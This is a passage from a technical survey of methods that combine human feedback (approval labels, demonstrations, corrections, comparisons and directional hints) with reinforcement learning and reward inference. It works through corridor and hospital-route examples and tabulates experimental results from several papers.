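The 2010 experiments used two trainers' models, the best of 19 and one from near the middle, in runs of 500 episodes. All four methods in the table could beat SARSA(λ) alone. Only action biasing and control sharing also earned more total reward over the run than the best trainer's model did without reinforcement learning. Even with twice as many episodes, SARSA(λ) alone did not reach the final performance of most of the successful combinations, so the gain was not just faster early learning.

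The 2012 paper repeated the mountain-car tests and added cart pole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole balanced on it, with a reward of +1 for each time step the pole stays up. To count as a full success, a method had to beat both SARSA(λ) and the trainer's model, in total reward and in reward at the end of the run. Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully on both tasks. Q augmentation succeeded fully on cart pole but earned significantly less reward than those two. Reward shaping, even at the best weight tested, made no significant difference to learning on cart pole. Knox and Stone found much the same ranking when they compared how badly each method did with a poorly chosen weight, and whether a weight that suited one task also suited the other.

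They explain the ranking by where the guidance enters. Shaping rewards are meant to guide exploration, but they do so only indirectly, by distorting the values the learner is trying to estimate. Action biasing and control sharing steer exploration directly and let the learner record what actually happened. Q augmentation does some of both and ranked between them.

The explanation is plausible, though the cart-pole result comes from a single model of approval, which one author trained. The reward shaping in these tests was also a plain bonus for approved actions, and it did speed up learning in mountain car. So the results are evidence against adding approval as a bonus, rather than against reward shaping in general.

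The claim that the learner's values stay accurate needs a small qualification. SARSA(λ) estimates the value of the behaviour it is following, including the trainer's influence, so its estimates have to shift again as that influence goes away. Q-learning, a related algorithm, doesn't have this problem because it always assumes the learner will take the best next action.

### Fading the guidance out

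A trainer who favours a mediocre route can keep the learner on it for as long as the guidance lasts. In the sequential tests, where the human training came first, Knox and Stone therefore reduced the weight w after each episode for every method in the table except Q augmentation. In 2010 the factor was 0.98, which halves the influence every 34 episodes and leaves 13% of it after 100. Three of the four successful methods had a fading weight, and none of the unsuccessful ones did. This suggests that fading helps, but the methods also differed in other ways, and the experiment did not vary the fading separately.

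Reducing w by episode count is risky with reward shaping. If the bonus makes a loop yield more reward than reaching the goal, as it did in the corridor, the episode never ends, so w never falls. Limiting episode length or fading w by time step avoids this.

The schedule also assumes that the trainer has finished before reinforcement learning begins. The 2012 paper added a version in which the trainer can step in at any time. A single weight no longer works, because advice about one part of the task would strengthen an outdated opinion about another. Knox and Stone instead made the weight depend on how recently the trainer had taught in similar states:

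w = c × (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

The list f gives the current strength of each feature of the task, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of its entries. The list e holds a trace between 0 and 1 for each feature, and e · f is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The largest weight allowed is c. While the trainer is teaching, each trace rises by 0.2 times the strength of its feature, up to 1. When the trainer isn't teaching, all traces shrink by a constant factor at every step.

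With one feature per square of the corridor, w is c times the trace of the current square. Three steps of teaching on square 1 raise its trace to 0.6, so w is 0.6c there and zero on squares where the trainer hasn't taught. Once the trainer stops, w on square 1 shrinks towards zero, and the learner goes back to following the task reward. If the features overlap, teaching in one state also raises w somewhat in neighbouring states.

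One of the authors did all the training in the test of this version. The test covered action biasing and control sharing, with teaching either from the start or after 20 to 25 episodes of unaided learning. Each condition had only three runs. All the guided conditions earned more reward on average than SARSA(λ), and the weakest of them on cart pole earned almost twice as much. The authors say the samples were too small to show statistical significance. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but doesn't measure how much it helps.

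### Deriving the weight from the teacher's reliability

In all these methods, someone has to find a good w by trial and error. Griffith and colleagues instead derived how much influence feedback should have. Their policy-shaping algorithm, Advise, multiplies π_R by π_F.

Assume, besides the fixed reliability C, that exactly one action in each state is right. If action a is the right one, a "right" label on it has probability C and a "wrong" label has probability 1 − C. For every other action the two are reversed. Multiply the probabilities of all the labels given in that state and drop the factors that are the same whichever action is the right one. Comparing action a with action b then leaves

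π_F(a | s) / π_F(b | s) = [C / (1 − C)]^(Δ(a) − Δ(b))

where Δ(a) is the number of "right" labels for a minus the number of "wrong" ones. One label of each kind cancels out.

With C at 0.8, each additional "right" multiplies the odds by 4, so two of them for stepping right from square 1 give odds of 16 to 1. Suppose the learner's own experience gives that step a probability of only 0.4, which is odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying the two gives 32 to 3, or a probability of 32/35 = 0.91. (Language-model training uses a product of the same form, with an earlier version of the model in place of π_R.)

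A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting the labels turns them into values after all. The objection has some merit. Many learners choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), which is the exponential-choice formula with 1/τ in place of β. For such a learner, multiplying by π_F has the same effect as adding τ ln[C / (1 − C)] to Q for every net "right" label. This is action biasing with the label count as Ĥ, except that the weight now follows from the teacher's reliability, which one could estimate by checking a sample of labels.

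The same calculation shows that one mistaken label can outweigh accurate value estimates. The true values at square 1 are 9 for right and 7.29 for left. With τ at 1.5, a learner that knows these values exactly prefers right by about 3.1 to 1. One label that mistakenly approves going left, at C = 0.8, favors left by 4 to 1. Together, these ratios make the learner go left 56% of the time. Only more labels could correct this, because further experience changes neither ratio.

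Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which is less prone to this problem. It stores a probability distribution for each action's value, draws samples from these distributions, and counts how often each action has the highest value. As experience accumulates, the distributions narrow and π_R becomes more certain, so a fixed number of labels has less and less influence. In practice, π_R became certain too quickly, and they had to tune an extra exploration setting by hand for each game.

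### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping on a 5 × 5 Pac-Man board with one ghost and a 4 × 4 version of Frogger. They varied how many actions the simulated teacher labelled and how many of its labels were correct. Each entry below is an average over 500 runs of 300 episodes. A score of 0 means the learner collected as much reward as it did without feedback, and 1 means it collected the maximum possible.

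| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action labelled, all labels correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Every action labelled, 55% of labels correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 10% of actions labelled, all labels correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
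| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% of actions labelled, 80% of labels correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The paper's own table prints the settings of the two middle conditions the wrong way round. Its text and graphs support the assignment given here.)

Advise helped most when the feedback was perfect and did almost no harm when the feedback was nearly worthless. At C = 0.55 a label multiplies the odds by only 1.22, so the labels had little effect. Control sharing did much worse than it had for Knox and Stone. It lets either the feedback or the learner make each decision, so it can't combine them, and an unreliable teacher may end up making most of the decisions.

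The comparison gave Advise an advantage, because it received the true value of C in every condition, while the other three methods kept settings that the authors had tuned for perfect feedback. The authors then tried different reward sizes for action biasing and confirmed that it is hard to tune. On Pac-Man, counting each label as 1,000 points beat the unaided learner when 80% of labels were correct, but did far worse than it when 55% were.

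They also tested all the methods on a 6 × 6 Frogger board with four cars, using the same settings. Advise still helped, but the other three methods had a negligible effect because their influence faded before the learner had explored the larger task.

Action biasing clearly won in one case, Pac-Man with moderately good feedback, scoring 0.25 against 0.13 for Advise. Griffith and colleagues suggest that it gave the labels more influence than they justified, but that this did no harm because labels were frequent. Their test of a misjudged C also suggests that trusting feedback too much can help. With a teacher who was right 80% of the time, assuming 55% removed nearly all the benefit, while assuming 100% made learning faster than the correct figure did. The product is the right way to calculate which action is probably best, but it doesn't guarantee the fastest learning.

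Still, assuming a perfect teacher is risky. At C = 1, a single "right" gives every other action in that state a probability of zero, and task reward cannot raise it again. If the label was a mistake, only another label can correct it, which may take a long time when feedback is rare. The paper recommends setting C slightly too high rather than too low.

### Tests with real teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to label the actions in recorded Pac-Man games. Every volunteer labeled the same actions, as did a program given one winning strategy. A learner then played 1,000 games with each set of labels. Its average score on one board was 426 without a teacher, 444 with the program's labels and 462 with the volunteers'. On a second board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413.

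The program was expected to do better than people, but it did worse because it marked down any move that differed from its own strategy, even when the move led to a win by another route. The volunteers may have accepted several good routes. The result also casts some doubt on using simulated teachers as a test, since these teachers can be worse than people in ways that an error rate doesn't describe.

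The learner in this study used a gentler formula than Griffith's. It judged each action separately, so praise for one action did not count against the others, and an action without labels kept a 0.5 probability of being good. In the corridor, two "right" labels at C = 0.8 raise the learner's 0.4 to only 0.56 instead of 0.91. This makes more sense where several actions may be good. Cederborg and colleagues also set C at a cautious 0.7. They point out that labels are not really independent, since somebody who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again, and a formula that treats them as independent would count ten copies of the same mistake as ten pieces of evidence.

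The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Learners did better when the system counted this silence as approval, even if the experimenters had told the volunteers that it would count as disapproval. But the recorded play was better than random, so approving of everything in it would have helped anyway. The result may reflect the quality of the recordings more than what people mean by silence.

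When the experimenters told volunteers that silence would mean approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371, about the same as with the program's labels.

All the human labels in this study existed before the learner started, and on these boards the learner always found an optimal policy eventually. The experiment therefore measured how much the labels speed up learning, not whether they can permanently prevent the learner from finding an optimal policy.

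### Using demonstrations as guidance

Demonstrations can steer a learner in much the same way as approval. Suay (2016) tested this in a doctoral thesis, using a simulated football exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. Three people each demonstrated 20 episodes. The system summarised the demonstrations as a policy and let the learner follow it part of the time, a method that closely resembles control sharing. By the end of training, learners with demonstrations kept the ball for 15.2 to 16.2 seconds on average, compared with 14.3 seconds for a learner without them. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three demonstrators.

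Suay then made one demonstrator perform badly by running the simulator about five times too fast, which cut the average demonstrated episode from 10.5 seconds to 4.3. This slowed learning, but the learner still reached 16.0 seconds. Poor advice about which action to take did little lasting harm here because the task reward ultimately determined what the learner did.

Inverse reinforcement learning can also be used for reward shaping. Suay's method infers a reward function from demonstrations, then uses it as a potential Φ alongside the original task reward. If the demonstrator was mediocre, the inferred reward will be inaccurate, but a potential-based term can't change which policy is best, so the learner can still do better than the demonstrator.

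The simplest version sets Φ equal to the inferred reward for each state. In the corridor, if the method correctly infers that only reaching the goal is rewarded, the three squares all have a potential of zero, and the learner gets no guidance on the way.

Suay's second version, which the thesis calls dynamic, learns separate action values for the inferred reward and uses them as the potential. These long-run values do rise towards the goal. If the potential is the best return from each square, the shaped reward equals the optimal advantage described earlier, so the learner can immediately tell good moves from bad ones.

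If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping could change which action looks best. The terms in the sum of shaping rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. The learner therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, as Q augmentation does.

According to Suay, both versions earned significantly more total reward than the earlier methods he compared them with, in a maze and in a Mario game with 27 state variables. Both also eventually outperformed the demonstrator, and the dynamic version learned faster. The demonstrations came from an expert, so these results don't show how well the method would work with less skilled demonstrators, whom it would often have to learn from.

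### Telling the learner which way to adjust

Labeling an action "wrong" doesn't show what the right action was, and a demonstration requires someone who can do the task. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback between these two, such as "more to the left". It trains a neural network on these hints to predict the correction a person would suggest for any state and action. The system applies the predicted correction to the learner's proposed action, runs the network on the corrected action, and repeats until the changes become very small or it reaches a fixed limit.

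A hint gives a direction but no distance, and the repetition makes up for this. In the navigation task, each hint stands for a turn of 20 degrees. If a robot proposes a heading 60 degrees too far to the right, three corrections fix the error, and the network should then predict that no further change is needed.

The system uses corrected actions in every second episode and stops correcting after a set number of episodes. It stores what happened and learns from it using the ordinary task reward. Like action biasing, the method changes which actions the learner tries but not how it learns from them.

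On a simplified billiards game, 500 to 1,000 hints cut the training needed by about a third. The same gain required five times as many labels that only marked whether an action was good. In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal with no reward on the way. Learning without human guidance was ineffective, but 350 to 500 hints were enough, compared with nearly ten times as many good-or-bad labels. Demonstrations did even better on this task and required only 50 to 100 examples, probably because simply heading for the goal works well.

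Programs supplied the feedback in these comparisons, and each comparison averaged five runs. In a separate trial, the authors gave 500 hints themselves in less than 40 minutes, choosing each time between "already right", "turn clockwise" and "turn anticlockwise". The resulting policy steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions, but the authors report no success rate.

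The learned corrections are less reliable when they have to be large. Schiavi and colleagues also used hints to adapt a finished navigation policy to a very different building. When they allowed corrections of up to 180 degrees, the success rate fell from 68% to 61% and the share of runs ending in a collision rose from 4% to 21%. A planning program that could make equally large corrections reached a 93% success rate, so large corrections could have helped, but the network had not learned the right ones.

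### Choosing a method

When the task reward is trustworthy, a sensible default is to let people influence which actions the learner tries and let the task reward alone determine what it learns from them. The form of the guidance then narrows the choice:

- For "right" and "wrong" labels, use Advise if one can estimate how often the teacher is correct. Use the gentler formula if several actions may be good.
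- For a model of graded approval, use action biasing with a fading weight.
- For a policy taken from demonstrations, use control sharing, provided the demonstrator is reasonably competent. Its results with unreliable labels were the worst of any method here.
- For directional hints, use corrected actions in some episodes, as in CueLearner.

Reward shaping makes sense when the designer can only change the reward, or when demonstrations can supply a potential. Approval alone is a poor source of potentials. Most of the formulas in this section don't apply to learners that adjust a policy directly and have no action values, and COACH is a more natural starting point for them. With any method, the influence of human guidance should shrink as the learner gains its own experience, either on a schedule or because the learner's policy becomes more certain.

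The evidence for this rule comes from small tasks and few trainers. Mountain car has two state variables and three actions, and the grids for Advise were at most 6 × 6. The comparison in which action biasing and control sharing performed best used three models of approval, one of them trained by an author. The largest group of trainers was the 26 volunteers who labelled Pac-Man games, and their labels were used to test only one way of combining the signals. Even moving from a 4 × 4 board to a 6 × 6 one made hand-tuned weights useless, so a designer should expect to retune them for each new task.

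## Learning one reward function from demonstrations and comparisons

If nobody has written a task reward, the system has to infer one from people's feedback, and there is no independent score to check the inferred reward against.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a general recipe for doing this with any mixture of signals. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice. The person could have done several things and did one of them, probably because it served the reward they had in mind. To use a new kind of feedback, a designer specifies what the options were and which robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability of the choice is then

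P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where c is the option the person chose, ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for, r gives the total reward of that behaviour, and the sum runs over all the options c′. This is the exponential-choice formula once more, with a wider range of things to choose from:

| Feedback | The options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | That path |
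| Comparison | The two paths on offer | That path |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the point it was pushed to |
| Stop | Switch the robot off, or do nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still for the remaining time. Nothing: the whole planned path |

If doing nothing counts as one of the robot's options, pressing its off switch is a comparison that shows the person would rather have the robot stand still than carry on, which is information about the reward. By the same reasoning, someone who watches and leaves the switch alone mildly endorses the robot's plan.

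Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the exponential formula. When all we know about a person is how far, on average, their choices fall short of the best option, the formula adds the fewest further assumptions, which makes it a reasonable default. A larger average shortfall means a smaller β.

If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed, their likelihoods multiply, whatever kinds they are:

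P(r | all feedback) ∝ P(r) × P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × …

Each kind can have its own β, which somebody has to set or estimate.

### Three routes through a hospital

A delivery robot can cross a hospital by three routes. Its reward is −time − w × noise, where w is the importance of quiet. The robot assigns equal probability to w being 0, 1 or 3. In this example, β is 1.

| Route | Time | Noise | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 3 |
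|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 2 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Courtyard | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Ward | 1 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −10 |

A nurse demonstrates the lobby route. If w is 1, the probability of this choice is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴) = 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.26 for w = 0, where the ward route would have been better, and 0.27 for w = 3, where the courtyard route would have been better. Rescaling these three values to add up to one gives probabilities of 0.24 for w = 0, 0.52 for w = 1 and 0.24 for w = 3.

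The nurse then says that the courtyard is better than the ward. The likelihood of that answer is 0.05 if w = 0, 0.50 if w = 1 and 0.998 if w = 3. Multiplying these likelihoods by the previous probabilities and rescaling gives new probabilities of 0.02, 0.51 and 0.47 for the three values of w.

The demonstration favoured w = 1 but did not separate w = 0 from w = 3. The comparison almost eliminated w = 0. It also brought w = 3 nearly level with w = 1, because the courtyard and the ward tie when w is 1. The remaining uncertainty affects the choice of route, since the robot should take the lobby if w is 1 and the courtyard if w is 3.

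Asking the nurse to compare the lobby and courtyard routes would help. If the nurse prefers the lobby, the probability that w = 1 rises to 0.72, and if the nurse prefers the courtyard, the probability that w = 3 rises to 0.71. Asking the nurse to choose between the ward and a new, silent route that takes 7 minutes could help more, because the answer would shift the odds between the two weights by a factor of 20, compared with 2.7 for the lobby and courtyard.

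A simpler version of the method treats every choice as flawless and discards any reward that disagrees with it. Here, the demonstration alone would leave only w = 1. But if the nurse's true weight was 3, the exponential formula gives a 0.27 probability of choosing the lobby by mistake, and the system would then permanently discard the correct weight.

Jeon and colleagues used the version that assumes flawless feedback to illustrate a combination nobody had tried. They began with 1,371 ways to weight efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table in a robot arm's reward. A hand-written reward that worked in two settings removed many of them, and one improved path and one comparison removed most of the rest. All the remaining weightings produced the correct path in those two settings and in two new ones. The researchers calculated the feedback from weights they already knew, so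 the example shows how the method works but doesn't test how well people can teach with it.

### How quickly each kind narrows the reward

Now let w be any number, and suppose the nurse never makes a mistake. The lobby is the best route whenever w is between 0.5 and 2, so one demonstration of it gives both limits, which would take two comparisons to find. Further demonstrations on the same three routes add nothing, but comparing the courtyard with the ward shows whether w is above or below 1. A demonstration shows only which option is best, while comparisons can also rank the others.

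In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal on a larger scale. With five pieces of feedback, all of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

For instance, even after every possible error-free comparison of the three routes, w could still be anywhere between 1 and 2. Narrowing that range would require different routes. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave this kind of ambiguity. Their teaching algorithm therefore first picks environments that constrain the reward in different ways, then picks the feedback to give in each. In unseen environments, the rewards learned this way worked better than those learned from uniform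 teaching with the same budget.

All this assumes flawless feedback. If the nurse sometimes makes mistakes, with the probabilities given by the exponential formula, enough repeated comparisons would reveal w even with these routes.

### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

The formula for a demonstration sums over every path the person could have shown. This sum is easy to compute for a hospital with three routes, but a robot arm has too many possible paths to list. One solution is to generate a few alternatives and train the reward model to score the demonstration higher than each of them.

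The alternatives the system generates can change the result. Splitting the nurse's demonstration into two comparisons, lobby over courtyard and lobby over ward, gives the weights probabilities of 0.23, 0.51 and 0.26, close to the original result. With only the courtyard as an alternative, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14, which suggests that noise doesn't matter. With only the ward, they are 0.13, 0.37 and 0.50, which suggests that noise matters a lot.

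Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, generate alternatives by smoothly deforming the demonstrated path at random. They handle a correction similarly: the corrected stretch should score higher than what the robot was doing and higher than deformed copies of the correction. Comparisons need no conversion. Each kind then contributes a Bradley–Terry penalty, and the system trains a neural network on the sum of the three:

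L = L(demonstrations) + L(corrections) + L(comparisons)

The number of deformed copies affects how much weight each kind of feedback gets, and Mehta and Losey gave all three kinds equal importance. The number should be chosen carefully because copies are not independent evidence. If the system counted each of the two hospital comparisons ten times, a single demonstration would raise the probability of w = 1 to 0.999.

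Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) object in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that this method teaches the model only that a demonstration is better than similar paths, even though the demonstration is also better than most other paths. They add that the method requires altering a path to produce another possible path. That is easy for a robot arm, but randomly altering camera images rarely produces a scene that could exist.

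### Tests on a robot arm

Mehta and Losey first tested the method with 15 simulated teachers, who taught a robot arm to carry a cup either close to a table or clear of a laptop. They measured regret, here the difference in true reward between the ideal path and the path the robot learned. Every version of the method received six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to significantly lower regret than six of one kind or three each of two kinds.

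This is good evidence for mixing kinds of feedback, since the algorithm and the amount of feedback stayed the same. But a demonstration usually takes a person longer than a comparison, so giving the same number of each doesn't take the same effort. The authors also point out that their system learned between corrections, whereas the teacher gave all the demonstrations before learning began, so some of the benefit may come from responding to the robot's latest mistakes.

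The mixed version also beat three other methods: copying the teacher's actions, an adversarial form of IRL, and a method developed for Atari games that uses demonstrations and then comparisons. The mixed version performed about as well as a Bayesian method like the one in the hospital example (p = 0.548), although the Bayesian method was given the relevant task features in advance.

Fifteen people then taught a real arm, five on each of three tasks. Everyone used all four methods, again with six pieces of feedback per method. When the task was to keep away from the person, Mehta and Losey's method had significantly lower regret than the other three. When the task was to carry a cup near the table or to scoop and pour, it significantly beat the adversarial and Atari methods but not simple copying.

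The participants thought their robot learned better with the mixed method than with any of the others. They did not report liking the variety of feedback more, and their preference for the mixed method over copying was not significant. Training took about 10 minutes with the mixed method and with copying, and more than 15 with the other two. This difference may have affected the ratings. The study did not test a version of the new method restricted to one kind of feedback, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from mixing.

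### Keeping a separate term for each kind

Another approach keeps an established method for each kind of feedback and combines the methods in one optimisation. Arenz and Neumann (2016), in *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, used ordinary IRL for demonstrations and turned comparisons and star ratings into constraints that the learned reward had to satisfy. In the hospital example, a preference for the courtyard over the ward would become the constraint w ≥ 1.

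In tests on an 8 × 8 grid that started with two demonstrations, each added kind of simulated feedback substantially improved the learned reward, but the improvements required a lot of data. Only about 60 of 10,000 comparisons affected the result, probably because the pairs came from random behaviour and most were redundant. On a 32 × 32 grid, the computation took 40 to 60 times as long as inverse reinforcement learning alone.

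Hard constraints assume that every comparison is correct, as the simulated ones were. A designer can instead add a penalty for each violated comparison, but must then decide how many comparisons count as much as one demonstration. The penalties may also behave differently during training. Brown and colleagues note that the usual penalty in a common neural-network form of IRL has no lower limit, so training can't simply continue until that penalty stops falling. To avoid balancing penalties by hand, *MAVRL* (2026) returns to an explicit likelihood for each kind of feedback.

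### Ranking everything together

Brown and colleagues express all the feedback as rankings. Their algorithm, LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations), ranks good demonstrations above everything the robot has done and failed demonstrations below it. If people have also ranked the demonstrations, it includes those rankings.

Each item then counts as a choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it. Suppose there are two good demonstrations, one better than the other, two paths produced by the robot, and one failure. The likelihood has four factors:

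- the better demonstration, chosen over the other demonstration, both robot paths and the failure;
- the other good demonstration, chosen over both robot paths and the failure;
- the first robot path, chosen over the failure;
- the second robot path, chosen over the failure.

The two robot paths are not ranked against each other unless somebody compares them, and that comparison would add another factor. The system trains the reward model on all of this data, uses the reward model to train the policy, collects new behaviour and comparisons, and repeats.

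*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* had already extended IRL to learn from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones, and pointed out that for some tasks failures are easier to produce on purpose than successes. LEOPARD puts failed demonstrations in the same ranking as the rest of its data.

The separate factors also prevent a problem that would arise if the system treated the good demonstrations as a group. For example, a robot that can only crawl might be given demonstrations of walking and running, with running ranked first. If the formula only requires a high score somewhere in the group, a high score for running is enough, and the model may score walking below crawling. A learner that has to discover walking before it can run may then never learn to run. In LEOPARD, walking has its own factor, which is small whenever crawling scores higher than walking.

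Brown and colleagues prove that, for this method, if the total penalty (the negative logarithm of the likelihood) is below ln 2, about 0.69, the model agrees with every ranking. A single pair in the wrong order would make one factor of the likelihood smaller than a half, and that factor alone would add more than ln 2 to the penalty. If the feedback is contradictory, the penalty can't fall below ln 2.

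The method's weak point is the assumption that good demonstrations are better than anything the robot does, now or later. If the robot surpasses the demonstrator, the method wrongly ranks the robot's best behaviour below the demonstrations. The assumption that failed demonstrations are worse than the robot's attempts can also be wrong. In one test environment, the robot's attempts could easily be as bad as the failed demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues removed the ranking between them.

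### When mixing did not help

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments: two walking robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), a grid with a dangerous edge (Cliff Walking) and a spacecraft landing (Lunar Lander). Programs supplied the feedback. They compared LEOPARD with two baselines: AILP, which combines adversarial imitation with a penalty for comparisons, and the common practice of training a reward model by IRL and then refining it with comparisons. The table gives the final true reward and its standard error over 16 runs, using each baseline's best setting in each environment.

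| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| LEOPARD, good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
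| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |
| AILP, comparisons and good demonstrations | 25 ± 226 | −172 ± 74 | −684 ± 32 | 150 ± 131 |
| IRL on good demonstrations, then comparisons | 1,540 ± 374 | 1 ± 163 | −1,720 ± 548 | −766 ± 216 |

(The Cliff Walking figures leave out runs with extremely low rewards. The paper's text names the full mixture as the best there, but its table favours good and failed demonstrations.)

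With the same two kinds of feedback, LEOPARD beat both baselines by a wide margin in all four environments. But it also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines couldn't use, and the authors had chosen the amount of feedback so that LEOPARD would do moderately well. The second baseline, IRL followed by comparisons, was also weak. It did worse in every environment than IRL on good demonstrations alone, which scored 1,790, 849, −159 and 1,780.

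The case for mixing is much less clear. Good demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant. Adding comparisons produced higher averages on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, but the differences are smaller than their standard errors. Comparisons alone failed completely on Cliff Walking, but comparisons with good demonstrations gave reasonable results on every task. A designer who doesn't know which kind of feedback will suit the task might choose that mixture as the safer option.

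If failed demonstrations helped anywhere, it was on Cliff Walking, and scores with them were far lower on both walking robots. Each mixture contained less of each kind of feedback than the single-kind tests did, so these results show the effect of splitting a fixed amount of feedback between kinds, not of adding failures to an existing set. The failures were also unusual in that they came from programs trained to score as badly as possible. A person's failed attempt is often a near miss, and the model might learn more from it.

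### Does all the feedback come from one reward?

These methods all assume that a single fixed reward explains every signal. Suppose the hospital robot has two teachers. A porter who doesn't care about noise (w = 0) demonstrates the ward route, and a night nurse who cares a lot (w = 3) demonstrates the courtyard route. Multiplying the likelihoods gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.63 and 0.02 for w = 0, 1 and 3. The most probable weight is w = 1, so the robot takes the lobby route, although neither teacher has that weight or demonstrated that route. With ten such demonstrations from each teacher, the probability of w = 1 rises to 0.997.

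The lobby happens to be a fair compromise here, scoring one point below each person's favourite route. But the calculation wasn't designed to find a compromise, and the growing confidence it produces is misplaced. One alternative is to infer a separate reward for each person. The designer then has to decide how to combine these rewards, and Jeon and colleagues describe doing that ethically as an open problem.

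One person may also want different things at different times. If the nurse wants speed by day and quiet by night, a single reward function can represent this by taking the time of day as an input, provided the system recorded it. A change of mind is harder, because the product of likelihoods gives last year's demonstration as much weight as today's.

The volunteers who trained virtual dogs in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment seem to be a clear counterexample to the idea that one reward function can explain people's feedback, since they rated the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Jeon and colleagues account for this by treating praise as a choice of what the robot did over what the person expected it to do, and punishment as the opposite choice. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 3 and the best route 5. With β at 1 and these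 same rewards, a trainer who expected the dog to walk through the green squares would praise the detour with probability 0.95, and one who expected the best route would praise it with probability 0.12. This explains why volunteers rated the bad and good dogs differently, but not why they also marked down the alright dog for the detour they had reason to expect. It also requires the system to know what each trainer expected.

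Sometimes a person has a fixed goal but can't demonstrate it. Mehta and Losey give the example of a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short. Comparisons wouldn't have this bias, since the teacher can still recognise a path that goes all the way. A designer who knows about the limitation can also leave the unreachable paths out of the set of options the teacher is assumed to choose from when demonstrating. In the hospital example, a nurse without a key to the courtyard chooses only between the lobby and the ward, so demonstrating the lobby makes w = 3 the most likely weight instead of w = 1. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get the set of options wrong, because nobody observes it.

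The likelihoods are also not independent if people can choose which kind of feedback to give. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, that suggests no correction would have been good enough. In a simulated grid with lava, a robot that took this into account learned a better reward than one that didn't. But when the simulated person chose the kind of feedback at random, the robot that treated the choice as informative learned a considerably worse reward.

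A more basic failure occurs when the true reward isn't among the candidates. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 teachers whose rewards depended on three features of a task, and gave each robot one demonstration followed by ten comparisons. A Bayesian method that was given all three features did better than their neural network. When it was given only two, it got worse with more comparisons, because it fit them all using those two features. The neural network, which had no list of features, did better in that case.

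A flexible model avoids some of these errors but loses the initial advantage of a correct list of features. Callaghan (2024) compared three structures for the reward function and found that a learner typically does best when its structure matches the teacher's. If a reward model can't represent what the teacher wants, adding another kind of feedback won't fix that.

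## Weighting signals of different reliability

When a system infers one reward from several kinds of feedback, its designer has to decide how much each kind counts. The designer can multiply the penalty for each kind by a hand-picked weight before adding them up, as Mehta and Losey did with equal weights. The designer can also give each kind its own rationality coefficient, β, or train a separate reward model on each kind and average their outputs.

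### How β acts as a weight

Suppose a robot considers two candidate rewards, A and B, equally likely. One demonstration favours A and three comparisons favour B. In each case the person chose between two options, and the chosen one is one unit better than the alternative under the favoured reward and one unit worse under the other. The denominator of the exponential-choice formula is then the same for both rewards and cancels, so each piece of feedback multiplies the odds of the reward it favours by e^β.

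The person demonstrates carefully, with a β of 2, but answers comparisons hastily, with a β of 0.5. The odds in favour of A are

e² / (e^0.5)³ = e^(2 − 1.5) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65

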